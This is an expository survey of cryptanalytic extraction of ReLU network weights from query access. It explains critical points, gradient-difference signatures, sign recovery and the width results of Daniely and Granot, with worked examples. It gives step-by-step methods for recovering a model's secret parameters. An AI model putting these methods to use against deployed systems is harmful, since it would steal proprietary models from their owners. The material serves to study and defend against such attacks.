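# Geometric Extraction of Neural Network Weights, and Whether Wide Layers Prevent It

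## ReLU networks, their linear regions, and what extraction means

Model extraction is the reconstruction of a machine-learning model by someone who can send it inputs and see its outputs but cannot look inside it. The model here is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers (its weights and biases) that are set by training on data. Firms often keep these numbers secret while selling or giving away use of the network. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, give two reasons for the secrecy. Good weights are expensive to produce, so firms treat them as trade secrets, and anyone who has them can search freely for inputs that fool the network or extract fragments of private training data from it.

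Networks built from the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, are unusually vulnerable to weight extraction. The ReLU is the function max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network with no other nonlinear operation is piecewise linear, so its graph consists of flat pieces that meet along creases. The position and angle of each crease depend on the weights of particular neurons, so an attacker who locates the creases can solve for the weights. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, recovered nearly a million parameters this way from a network that returned only a class label. Researchers still dispute how widely the method applies, and much of the dispute is about whether it fails when a layer has more neurons than inputs.

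### Layers and widths

In a fully connected network every neuron receives all the numbers that the previous layer produced. It multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and its own bias, and applies the ReLU to the total. Put the weights of a layer's neurons into the rows of a matrix A and their biases into a vector b, and the layer computes ReLU(Ax + b). Affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) thus alternate with ReLUs, and a last affine map without a ReLU produces the output. With one hidden layer the whole network is

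f(x) = A₂ · ReLU(A₁x + b₁) + b₂.

Papers describe a network by the widths of its layers. A 784-128-1 network takes 784 numbers, such as the pixels of a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit, passes them to a hidden layer of 128 neurons, and returns one number. It has about 100,000 weights and biases.

A layer is contractive when it has no more neurons than inputs and expansive when it has more. The hidden layer of a 784-128-1 network is contractive. In a 10-20-20-1 network, the first hidden layer has 10 inputs and 20 neurons, so it is expansive, with an expansion factor (width divided by number of inputs) of 2. The second hidden layer has 20 inputs and 20 neurons, so it is contractive. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov remark that most small networks are contractive, while almost all the interesting ones have an expansive layer somewhere. One prominent exception is the image classifier attacked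 in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023). It has 3072 inputs and eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, and none of its layers is expansive because images have so many pixels.

### Flat pieces and creases

Take any input x and note which neurons are active there, meaning that their ReLU receives a positive number. If no neuron sits exactly at zero, small changes to x leave that list as it is. While the list stays fixed, each ReLU either copies its input or outputs zero, which is the same as multiplying by 1 or by 0. A layer of ReLUs then amounts to a diagonal matrix I of ones and zeros, and a network with two hidden layers becomes

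f(x) = A₃I₂(A₂I₁(A₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃ = Γx + β, where Γ = A₃I₂A₂I₁A₁

and β collects the constants. A set of inputs on which no neuron switches between active and inactive is a linear region, and on it the network is this single affine function. At the border with a neighbouring region one diagonal entry flips and Γ changes, so the output stays continuous but takes on a new slope. An input at which exactly one neuron's ReLU receives zero is a critical point of that neuron (some papers say "witness").

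The critical points of a first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b are the inputs x where w·x + b = 0. Because this is a single linear equation, its solutions form a hyperplane, which is a line if the network has two inputs, a plane if it has three, and a 783-dimensional flat set if it has 784. The vector w is perpendicular to this critical hyperplane, so the hyperplane's orientation determines the ratios between the neuron's weights.

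The critical points of a deeper neuron form a bent surface. Suppose a network has two inputs, its first layer outputs u = ReLU(x₁) and v = ReLU(x₂), and a second-layer neuron receives u + v − 1. Where x₁ and x₂ are both positive, the second-layer neuron's critical points lie on the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 1. Where x₂ is negative, v is zero and the condition becomes x₁ = 1, a vertical line. Where x₁ is negative, it becomes x₂ = 1, a horizontal line. Together these pieces form a path that comes in from the left, turns at (0, 1), runs diagonally to (1, 0), and then turns straight down. Both turns are where the path crosses the critical line of a first-layer neuron.

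Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that this holds in general. For all networks outside a set of measure zero, if the network computes different affine functions on any two neighbouring regions, a neuron's critical set bends exactly where it meets the critical set of a neuron in an earlier layer. So when two creases cross, the one that bends belongs to the deeper neuron, and if neither bends, the two neurons are in the same layer. The condition on neighbouring regions can fail, for example where a whole layer is inactive and creases vanish from the output.

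The bent path in the example becomes the straight line u + v = 1 when plotted in u and v. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, describe the recursive step of the attacks in these terms. An attacker who knows the first layer can convert inputs into that layer's outputs, and in those coordinates the second layer's creases are flat again.

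### What no query can reveal

Some changes to a ReLU network's weights leave every output the same. One is reordering the neurons of a hidden layer and reordering the next layer's weights to match. Another is multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by a positive constant c and dividing its outgoing weights by c, which works because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every positive c. For example, a neuron with weights (2, −1) and bias 3, whose output the next layer multiplies by 5, contributes 4 × 5 = 20 at the input (1, 1). Doubling its weights and bias to (4, −2) and 6 and halving the outgoing weight to 2.5 gives the same contribution, 8 × 2.5 = 20.

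Multiplying by a negative constant has a different effect. Multiplying the same neuron by −1 gives weights (−2, 1) and bias −3, so at (1, 1) its ReLU receives −4 and outputs zero, which no outgoing weight can turn into 20. The crease stays on the line 2x₁ − x₂ + 3 = 0, but the active side switches. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) describe it this way in *Beyond Scalar Probes* and conclude that an attacker who has located the hyperplane must still find out which side is active before the copy can work.

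These freedoms depend on the activation. The tanh function, which older networks used, is odd, so flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together leaves the network's function unchanged, but positive rescaling does not. Smooth modern activations such as GELU allow no rescaling at all, according to *Interfaces and Modules* (2026).

Some ReLU networks also have symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling, meaning other changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged. Canales-Martínez and colleagues point out that two neurons with identical weights and biases can be merged, and that a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero can be removed. *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks* constructs, for any architecture whose widths never increase, a network with no such extra symmetries, while Rolnick and Körding show that a set of networks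 of positive measure does have less obvious ones. According to *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), extra symmetries appear to become more common with depth and rarer as input dimension and width grow together. On that evidence, width does not make the weights any less determined by the function, so any protection it offers must come from making them harder to recover.

### When a copy counts as an extraction

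Since the original weights are out of reach even in principle, the goal is a network that computes the same function. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov make this precise. Two networks f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set S of inputs if, for x drawn from S,

Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ε is the error the definition tolerates, and δ is the share of inputs on which the copy may exceed it. Setting δ = 0 gives a worst-case bound over S, and ε = δ = 0 gives a perfect copy. In their experiments S is the set of inputs whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1, so the guarantee covers meaningless noise as well as natural images. They also report the largest error in any single weight, which makes sense only once the two networks have the same neuron order and scaling.

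Checking that a copy is perfect is hard. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) proved in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that deciding whether two networks agree on all inputs is NP-hard in general, even with both sets of weights.

Training a copy on the target's answers is less ambitious than recovering the target's weights. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues explain in *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) that a copy can match most of the target's predictions without determining the target's weights. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a small image classifier with the same starting weights and the same order of training data as the original. The copies agreed with the original on 93.7% of test images and 65.7% of random inputs.

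### What the attacker reads

Cryptographers call a black box that answers queries an oracle. Extraction depends as much on what the oracle returns as on what is inside it. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five kinds of answer, which Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues label S1 to S5. The example below uses a hypothetical classifier with three classes and a photograph of a dog.

| Setting | What the oracle returns | Example |
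|---|---|---|
| S1, hard label | name of the winning class | dog |
| S2 | winning class and its probability | dog 0.91 |
| S3 | the k most likely classes with probabilities (here k = 2) | dog 0.91, cat 0.08 |
| S4 | probabilities of all classes | dog 0.91, cat 0.08, car 0.01 |
| S5, raw output | the last layer's numbers, or logits | dog 4.0, cat 1.5, car −0.5 |

The softmax converts the logits into positive probabilities that sum to one. Because it is smooth, the creases remain visible in the probabilities, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues note that their attack can use softmax values as well as logits. The hard-label setting is much harder because, with two classes, each query returns a single bit. At most creases the label is the same on both sides, so the attacker does not notice crossing them.

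The attacks also assume that the attacker can submit any real numbers as input, that the network is fully connected with ReLUs throughout, and that the arithmetic is precise, usually 64-bit. Most attacks take the layer widths as known, but Rolnick and Körding infer them from the creases.

### One layer, one neuron, one sign at a time

The general plan resembles breaking a block cipher, as Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov observed. A cipher's rounds, like a network's layers, alternate secret linear steps with public nonlinear ones, and an analyst can try to remove the rounds or layers in order.

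The attacker begins with the first hidden layer and collects critical points, for instance by moving along a random straight line and noting where the slope of the output jumps. These points belong to neurons in every layer, so the attacker has to sort them. All the critical points of a first-layer neuron lie on the same hyperplane, so measurements at any of them give the same perpendicular direction. For a deeper neuron, the direction varies from place to place. A direction that recurs therefore identifies a first-layer neuron. The attacker uses the change in slope across that neuron's hyperplane to compute its signature, which is its weights and bias up to one unknown multiplier. The size of the multiplier doesn't matter because the next layer's weights can compensate for it, but the attacker must still recover its sign.

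This division makes the problem tractable. A 784-128-1 network has about 100,000 unknowns, but an attacker can recover the signatures of its 128 hidden neurons separately, each time solving linear equations for 784 weights and a bias. The signs are harder to separate in this way. If an attacker could test them only jointly, a layer of 256 neurons would have 2²⁵⁶ possible combinations.

Once the attacker knows the signatures and signs, they can compute the first layer's output for any input without a query. They then "peel off" that layer and repeat the process on the remaining network, which has one fewer layer. The last layer has no ReLU, so the attacker can recover it by solving linear equations.

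The attacker loses some freedom with each peeled layer, however. The attacker can still choose any x, but the second layer receives only the first layer's possible outputs, which are never negative and, at a typical input, are zero for about half the neurons. A deeper layer's space of control is the set of small changes the attacker can cause at its input. If the first layer turns 10 inputs into 20 outputs, the second layer's space of control has at most 10 of the 20 possible dimensions.

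### Baum and Fefferman

The idea of finding neurons by their hyperplanes predates the popularity of ReLUs. Eric Baum's *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries* (1991) concerns networks of threshold units, which output one of two values depending on which side of a hyperplane the input lies. Baum and Lang describe the central step in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*. If two inputs give different answers, some hidden unit's hyperplane must cross the segment between them, and repeated queries at the midpoint close in on a point of that hyperplane. If the network has n inputs, n − 1 further points on the same hyperplane give n equations for the unit's n unknown weights.

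Baum proved that a learner that can query a network with up to four hidden units can learn it in polynomial time, whereas learning such networks from examples alone can be NP-hard. In tests on random networks with 200 inputs and 200 hidden units, Baum and Lang found at least 197 of the 200 hyperplanes in each of five trials. A variant for deeper threshold networks runs in time polynomial in the larger of the number of inputs and the number of first-layer units, but exponential in the smaller.

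Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, instead assumed that someone has all of a network's outputs. He proved that, for tanh networks that meet some generic conditions, these outputs determine the number of layers, their widths, and the weights and biases up to reordering and sign flips. The conditions, as Fefferman and Markel state them in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, include that no weight is zero and that no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value. The proof extends the network's output to complex-valued inputs, where tanh has poles, points at which it becomes infinite. For a network with a single input, the poles of each first-layer neuron are evenly spaced, and their spacing and offset give its weight and bias up to sign. Poles of deeper neurons accumulate around those of the layer before, so this argument too works through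 the network one layer at a time. But it requires exact knowledge of the output everywhere, and gives no finite number of queries after which an attacker could stop. In a ReLU network, an attacker can use the creases in place of poles, and can find one from raw outputs by binary search along a line.

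## Extracting a network with one narrow hidden layer

If a network has a single hidden layer, the attacker doesn't need to sort the creases by layer, because they all belong to the same one. The attacker still has to find the critical points, the signatures, the signs and the output layer. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still describes the current attacks in these steps.

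A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to extract by hand:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) − ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ + 1).

Suppose the attacker knows that there are two hidden neurons and can read f at any x, but knows none of the weights or biases.

### Finding a critical point

The attacker picks a random point u and a random direction v and follows the output along the line u + tv. A neuron with weights w and bias b receives w·u + b + t(w·v), which is linear in t, so it passes through zero exactly once unless the line runs parallel to the neuron's hyperplane. A long enough line therefore crosses every hidden neuron's hyperplane.

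Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, calculated how long the line segment must be for networks without biases. If u and v have normally distributed coordinates, the chance that a given neuron's crossing lies beyond t = ±l is at most 2/(πl). With h neurons and l = h², the chance of missing at least one is at most 2/(πh), or about 0.5% for 128 neurons.

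In the example, along the line x₂ = 0 with t = x₁, the output is 0 up to t = −1/3, then −3t − 1 up to t = 2, and −t − 5 after that. The slopes are 0, −3 and −1, and the two points where the slope changes are the critical points of the two neurons.

A binary search can locate such a bend. The attacker compares the slopes at the two ends of an interval, cuts the interval in half, and keeps a half whose ends have different slopes. Each round adds only one bit of precision. Jagielski and colleagues found a faster method that relies on the output being linear between bends. Suppose the output is −4 with slope −3 at t = 1, and −9 with slope −1 at t = 4. If there is only one bend in between, it must lie where these two lines meet, at t = 2 and height −7. The attacker queries (2, 0), gets −7 as predicted, and accepts the point. This method locates the bend to more than 20 bits of precision with a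 handful of queries.

The last query is meant to detect intervals with more than one bend. If two bends turn the same way, the outer lines meet at a height that differs from the output there, so the attacker knows to split the interval. Bends that turn opposite ways can go undetected. In the example, the interval from t = −6 to t = 4 contains both bends, but the outer lines meet at t = −5 and height 0, and the output there is also 0. Carlini and colleagues mention such failures and say that they do not occur in practice. The attacker can also catch this one at the next step, because the gradient is the same on both sides of (−5, 0).

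### Subtracting two gradients

Write the network as f(x) = Σ aⱼ·ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) + c, where aⱼ is the weight from hidden neuron j to the output. Inside a linear region, the gradient of f is the sum of aⱼwⱼ over the active neurons. Now compare the gradients just either side of neuron i's hyperplane. Every other neuron is in the same state on both sides and contributes the same amount to both gradients, so the subtraction removes it:

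(gradient where i is active) − (gradient where i is inactive) = aᵢwᵢ.

At (2, 0) in the example, the first neuron's input is 0 and the second's is 7. The second neuron is active on both sides of the first neuron's boundary and contributes −(3, −1) = (−3, 1) to each gradient. The gradient is (−3, 1) where the first neuron is inactive and 2·(1, 2) + (−3, 1) = (−1, 5) where it is active, a difference of (2, 4).

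The attacker cannot separate aᵢ from wᵢ in this difference, but aᵢ multiplies every weight of the neuron equally and cancels in a ratio. With g⁺ and g⁻ for the two gradients, the ratio of the neuron's weights from inputs k and 1 is

wᵢₖ / wᵢ₁ = (g⁺ₖ − g⁻ₖ) / (g⁺₁ − g⁻₁).

This formula doesn't depend on which side the attacker calls plus, since swapping the sides flips the signs of both the numerator and the denominator. In the example the ratio is 4/2 = 2, so setting the first weight to 1 gives the signature (1, 2). The neuron's input is zero at its critical point, so the bias is b = −(1·2 + 2·0) = −2.

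An attacker who sees only outputs has to estimate the gradients from small steps, as (f(x + εeₖ) − f(x))/ε, where eₖ is a step of length 1 along input k. With 784 inputs this takes 785 queries on each side of the crease, or 1,570 in all, which is the number used by the simplest estimator that Abad and colleagues tested. No step may cross another neuron's hyperplane, or the difference will mix the weights of two neurons. The two creases of the example cross at (0, 1), and an attacker who measured the gradients on opposite sides of both would get (2, 4) + (−3, 1) = (−1, 5), whose ratio of −5 matches neither neuron.

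Jagielski et al. and Carlini et al. step forwards and backwards from the critical point along each input in turn and compare the two slopes, rather than choosing one point on each side of the crease. This allows larger steps, which reduces rounding error, but it loses the signs of the weights relative to each other, because a forward step along one input may lead to the active side while a forward step along another leads to the inactive side.

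For the second neuron, slope differences along the axes give the sizes of the weights but not their relative sign. At (−1, −2), one of its critical points, the first neuron is inactive. The slope along x₁ is −3 ahead and 0 behind, and the slope along x₂ is 0 ahead and 1 behind. The differences are −3 and −1, both negative, although the weights are 3 and −1. To find the relative sign, the attacker takes a third measurement along the diagonal (1, 1). The slope there is −2 ahead and 0 behind, a difference of size 3 − 1 rather than 3 + 1, so the weights have opposite signs. Scaled to a first weight of 1, the signature is (1, −1/3) with bias 1/3.

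If the network has several outputs, every query returns all of them, and each output gives its own gradient difference. Abad and colleagues arrange these differences as the rows of a matrix. Every row is a multiple of the same vector wᵢ, so the attacker can combine the rows into a better estimate without extra queries. In a network with one hidden layer, the columns are also multiples of one vector, which holds the neuron's outgoing weights.

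Signature recovery works for a hidden layer of any width, as long as no two neurons share a hyperplane and the attacker can find a critical point of each neuron that lies away from the other neurons' hyperplanes.

### Finding the active side

The attacker now knows that the first neuron switches on the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 2 but not on which side it is active. Measurements near the crease alone cannot determine the side, because ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z, so a neuron active on the other side plus a linear function produces exactly the same crease. In the example, the reversed neuron 2·ReLU(−x₁ − 2x₂ + 2) plus a linear function of gradient (−1, 5) also gives the gradients (−1, 5) and (−3, 1). To rule out the reversed neuron, the attacker has to know how the rest of the network behaves, and the simplest way is to hold the rest of the network fixed.

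The direction (1, 3) is perpendicular to the second neuron's weights, since 3·1 − 1·3 = 0. Along it the second neuron's input doesn't change, while the first neuron's input rises by 1 + 2·3 = 7 per unit. Starting from (2, 0), the attacker queries one unit ahead and one unit behind:

| Input | First neuron receives | Second neuron receives | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 7 | −7 |
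| (1, −3) | −7 | 7 | −7 |

The output changes at rate 14 on one side and 0 on the other. The flat side must be the inactive one, so the neuron is active where x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 is positive, and the signature already has the right sign. If the output had been flat towards (3, 3), the attacker would have multiplied the weights and the bias by −1.

For the second neuron, the attacker uses the direction (2, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 2). The output is 0 at (−1, −2), falls to −7 at (1, −3), and stays at 0 at (−3, −1), so this signature also has the right sign. The attacker can test the neurons in any order, because a direction perpendicular to w is also perpendicular to −w, so the signs of the other neurons don't matter.

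Carlini and colleagues describe this test as finding two inputs, one that raises a single neuron's value by 1 and one that lowers it by 1, with the rest of the layer unchanged. Jagielski and colleagues instead start from a single input at which all hidden neurons receive zero, (0, 1) in the example, and need only three queries per neuron.

This step requires a narrow layer. For each neuron, the attacker needs a direction that is perpendicular to the weight vectors of all the other neurons but not to that neuron's own. Such directions exist for every neuron only if the weight vectors are linearly independent (none is a linear combination of the others), which is impossible when the number of neurons h is greater than the number of input dimensions d. With 784 inputs and 128 neurons, each direction must satisfy 127 conditions on 784 numbers, which leaves a 657-dimensional space of directions.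 If the two-input example had a third neuron, there would in general be no direction that changes only one neuron's input.

### The output layer

The two recovered neurons output r₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) and r₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂/3 + 1/3). The target must equal a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + c for some a₁, a₂ and c, and three of the queries from the sign tests are enough to find them. At (−3, −1) both neurons are inactive and the output is 0, so c = 0. At (2, 0) the hidden outputs are 0 and 7/3 and the output is −7, so a₂ = −3. At (3, 3) they are 7 and 7/3 and the output is 7, so a₁ = 2. The copy is

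2·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) − 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂/3 + 1/3),

which is the same function as the target. The only difference is that a factor of 3 has moved from the second neuron's incoming weights to its outgoing weight. For larger networks the attacker solves the same kind of linear system by least squares, and Jagielski and colleagues also reuse earlier queries, so that the last step costs none.

### From gradients to outputs

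Milli and colleagues approached extraction through explanations of a model's decisions. People affected by those decisions may want to know the reasons, and a common kind of explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that mattered most. The most basic saliency map is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Milli and colleagues pointed out that a firm that publishes such maps reveals much of the model. For a linear model, the gradient is the weight vector, so one query is enough to recover it.

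"Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations" considers a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of h neurons, linearly independent weight vectors and no biases. It proves that on the order of h·log h gradient queries recover the function exactly, with high probability. The number of queries does not depend on d. No method can do much better, because the network has about d·h parameters and each query returns only about d numbers. The paper's algorithm uses the binary search along a line, and the paper credits Baum's work on threshold networks for the geometric idea.

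Their sign step differs from the one above. They put each recovered weight vector into the copy twice, once in each orientation, and solve 2h linear equations to find which one belongs. The proof needs linear independence only for this step, so the narrow layer was already needed only for the signs, not the signatures. They also showed that an attacker without gradients can estimate each gradient from d further output queries, which raises the total number of queries to the order of d·h·log h.

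Their experiments tested a less exact method, training a copy to match the target's gradients. On a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, while a copy trained only on outputs needed 1,000 queries. Smoothing the gradients, as some saliency maps do, made almost no difference.

Jagielski and colleagues turned the method into a working attack that uses the network's outputs. They assumed that the hidden layer was narrower than the input and that the outputs were computed in 64-bit arithmetic, and they trained target networks with 16 to 512 hidden neurons. The input had at least 100 more dimensions than the hidden layer in their experiments, so linearly dependent weights were very unlikely, and they found none. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the copies of networks with up to 50,000 parameters gave the same label as the target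 on all 10,000 test images. At 100,000 parameters, the copy and the target disagreed on two images.

The average error in the recovered first-layer weights was below one in a million for one of these networks, but a few weights had large errors. About one gradient estimate in 10,000 was wrong, or roughly ten bad weights in a 784-128-1 network. A single bad weight would do little harm by itself, but the attacker computes the neuron's bias from its weights, and a wrong bias affects every input. In the worst reported extraction of a 128-neuron network, the copy agreed with the target on only 80% of inputs. Keeping the extracted weights and training only a correction to the biases and the output layer raised agreement to 99.75%.

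### The 2020 results

Carlini and colleagues kept the same steps and added a refinement that removed most of the error. After a first extraction, they used the copy to compute many points where a given neuron's input should be zero. They searched a short segment around each point for the true crease, then solved for the weights again using the corrected points. This typically reduced the relative error in a layer's weights from about 2^−15 to 2^−35 or better. They ran their attack and the earlier one on two networks with a single hidden layer.

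| Network | Attack | Queries | Worst-case output error | Largest weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | Jagielski and colleagues | 2^18.2 | 2^4.5 | 2^−1.7 |
| 784-32-1 | Carlini and colleagues | 2^19.2 | 2^−27.4 | 2^−30.2 |
| 784-128-1 | Jagielski and colleagues | 2^20.2 | 2^5.1 | 2^−1.8 |
| 784-128-1 | Carlini and colleagues | 2^21.5 | 2^−24.7 | 2^−29.4 |

On the larger network, the extraction used 2^21.5 queries, or about three million (30 for each parameter), and took less than an hour. Its worst-case error is 2^−24.7, or about 4 × 10^−8, compared with about 34 for the earlier attack. Carlini and colleagues calculate these figures as upper bounds from the differences between the true and recovered weights. The earlier attack's bound is close to its observed error, which reached 2^4.8, or about 28, over a billion random inputs. This is compatible with near-perfect agreement on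 test images, because errors can be large on other inputs without changing the labels on natural images.

On the 784-128-1 network, the 2020 attack was more accurate than the earlier one but used about two and a half times as many queries. The paper's headline claim of 100 times fewer queries refers to deeper networks.

It is less clear what data the target networks were trained on. The abstract of the 2020 paper describes the 100,000-parameter network as trained on MNIST. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, who built on the 2020 signature method in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024), say that all the 2020 paper's tests used models trained on random data. The difference probably matters little for a single hidden layer. Abad and colleagues re-tested the 2020 signature estimator on networks with 784 inputs and 8 or 32 hidden neurons, some with random weights and some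 trained on MNIST. In 64-bit arithmetic, the median error in a neuron's weights and bias was about 10^−10 for both kinds.

Arithmetic precision matters much more. When the same networks ran in 32-bit arithmetic, the median error rose to between 0.004 and 0.008. At 16 bits, rounding noise completely hides the small steps, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026), which fits a wider network to the outputs instead.

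## What has been proved about shallow networks of any width

The sign test fails when the hidden layer is wider than the input. Two groups have proved that an attacker who reads exact outputs does not need the test if the network has only one hidden layer. Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, recover almost every such network exactly, whatever its width. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, approximate every such network, including those the first algorithm misses. A 2022 theorem shows that some networks with six hidden layers resist every efficient query attack, provided that a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

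### A wrong sign adds only an affine term

A third neuron makes the hidden layer of the earlier two-input example expansive:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) − ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ + 1) + ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − 4).

In Daniely and Granot's algorithm, the attacker uses binary search along the first coordinate axis to find every crease, here at x₁ = −4, −1/3 and 2. The attacker then measures the network's affine function just left and right of each crease, and subtracts the left one from the right one.

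| Crease | Left of it | Right of it | Right minus left | Bend | Recovered term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −x₁ + x₂ − 4 | 0 | x₁ − x₂ + 4 | upward | +ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 4) |
| −1/3 | 0 | −3x₁ + x₂ − 1 | −3x₁ + x₂ − 1 | downward | −ReLU(−3x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
| 2 | −3x₁ + x₂ − 1 | −x₁ + 5x₂ − 5 | 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 4 | upward | +ReLU(2x₁ + 4x₂ − 4) |

Each difference is the neuron's affine function, scaled by the size of its outgoing weight and possibly with its sign flipped. The direction of the bend gives the sign of the outgoing weight. Because the ReLU is convex, a neuron with a positive outgoing weight bends the graph upward whichever side it is active on, and one with a negative outgoing weight bends it downward.

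The active side of each neuron is still unknown, and in this example the attacker has the first two neurons reversed. Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, reversing a neuron changes the output only by an affine function of the input, and the errors from any number of reversed neurons add up to a single affine function. The attacker can find it by comparing the target with the sum of the recovered terms at three points. At (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the target returns −1, −4 and 0, and the recovered terms add up to 4, 5 and 3. The differences are −5, −9 and −3, so the missing function is −4x₁ + 2x₂ − 5. The same identity turns it into two more neurons, ReLU(−4x₁ + 2x₂ − 5) − ReLU(4x₁ − 2x₂ + 5). The copy has five neurons instead of three and computes f exactly.

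With this method, the attacker's copy needs at most two extra neurons, however wide the layer is. Daniely and Granot instead leave the affine function in the copy as a separate term. They point out that earlier methods either limited the width or tried every combination of signs.

An attacker doesn't need the original signs to make a working copy. The missing function is the sum of the reversed neurons' true terms, here (−x₁ + x₂ − 4) + (−3x₁ + x₂ − 1), so recovering the signs would mean finding which neurons' terms add up to it.

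The argument requires that only a weighted sum follow the hidden layer. If another ReLU layer follows, the error is no longer affine after passing through it, so attacks on deeper wide networks need other ways to find the signs.

### General position

Daniely and Granot's theorem applies to networks they call δ-regular, where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the network is from a degenerate case. Along every coordinate axis, the creases must be between δ and 1/δ from the origin and at least δ apart, and no two linear pieces may share the same affine function. No other neuron's hyperplane may come within δ of a crease on an axis. No two neurons may have identical or nearly parallel hyperplanes, and no hyperplane may be nearly parallel to an axis. The attacker need not know the number of neurons in advance, because counting the creases on one axis gives it.

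For a δ-regular network with d inputs and h hidden neurons, the attacker needs on the order of h·d + h·log(1/δ) queries. This number grows in proportion to h, even when h exceeds d.

The networks that are not δ-regular for any δ form a set of measure zero. Daniely and Granot also prove that adding a random number between −2^−d and 2^−d to each weight of any network makes it δ-regular with probability at least 1 − 2^−d, for some δ with log(1/δ) polynomial in the size of the problem. The attack's running time depends on δ only through log(1/δ), so it takes polynomial time on the perturbed network. Daniely and Granot argue that trained networks are also likely to be regular, because training starts from random weights. They make an exception for pruned networks, because pruning sets many weights to zero and so makes hyperplanes parallel to axes.

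The assumption about arithmetic is much stronger. For one hidden layer and d inputs, the proof guarantees a δ of about 2^−2d, divided by further factors. With 784 inputs, the guaranteed δ is smaller than 2^−1568, and the algorithm takes steps smaller than δ, but 64-bit numbers carry only 53 significant bits. This is a worst-case bound, and Jagielski and colleagues did extract networks with 784 inputs in 64-bit arithmetic. But the theorem assumes exact real numbers, and Daniely and Granot describe their work as mostly theoretical for this reason.

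### Two hidden layers

Daniely and Granot count weight layers, so their "three-layer" networks have two hidden layers:

f(x) = u · ReLU(V·ReLU(Wx + b) + c),

with d inputs, h₁ neurons in the first hidden layer and h₂ in the second. They recover such a network in time polynomial in d, h₁, h₂ and log(1/δ) under three conditions. It must be δ-regular, it must have h₁ ≤ d, and its second layer must have what they call non-zero partial derivatives. To state the last condition, write F(y) = u · ReLU(Vy + c) for the function that the rest of the network computes from the first layer's output y. At every y with no negative coordinate, and for every coordinate j, the derivative of F must be non-zero both in the direction of increasing yⱼ and in the direction of decreasing yⱼ.

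If the weights are random, the derivative is zero only where every second-layer neuron is inactive, so the condition means that every possible y activates at least one of these neurons. Where none is active, the output is constant and the first layer's creases disappear.

A wide second layer makes this condition more likely to hold. Daniely and Granot show that if the second layer's weights and biases are random and as likely to be positive as negative, the chance that the condition fails is at most (e·h₂/h₁)^(h₁+1) / 2^h₂, where e ≈ 2.718. When h₂ is at least 3.5 times h₁, this bound goes to zero as the layers grow. For h₁ = 100 and h₂ = 350, the bound is about 3 in 10 million, but for h₁ = 10 and h₂ = 35 it is above 1 and so guarantees nothing. Their abstract states the requirement more loosely, as a first layer with fewer neurons than the second.

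The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker finds all the creases on the first axis and computes the hyperplane through each. Every first-layer hyperplane crosses the axis exactly once, so the list contains all of them, along with pieces of second-layer creases.
2. The attacker sorts the list by checking for bends, since only second-layer creases turn. For each candidate, the attacker carries straight on past every other hyperplane on the list and tests whether the crease is still there. If it is missing at any of these points, the candidate belongs to the second layer.
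3. The attacker finds the first layer's signs with the perpendicular-direction test, which h₁ ≤ d makes possible.
4. For any y without negative coordinates, the attacker can now solve for an input x that makes the first layer output y. This gives direct access to F, which is a network with one hidden layer, and the attacker extracts it as before.

In the last step the attacker cannot choose negative values of y, so they search the positive half of all h₁ axes instead of one whole axis. Some second-layer hyperplanes miss all of these half-axes, but only when the neuron's weights all have the same sign as its bias. The input to such a neuron never changes sign for any allowed y, so its contribution is affine and goes into the same leftover term as the sign errors.

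In the first layer, the algorithm must find the true signs, which it couldn't do if that layer were wide. In the second layer, the last one with ReLUs, the affine term makes up for wrong signs. The theorem therefore covers a 784-100-350-1 network for most random choices of weights, although its second layer is expansive, with 3.5 times as many neurons as inputs. The second layer's width doesn't stop the attack here because the attacker controls all of that layer's inputs.

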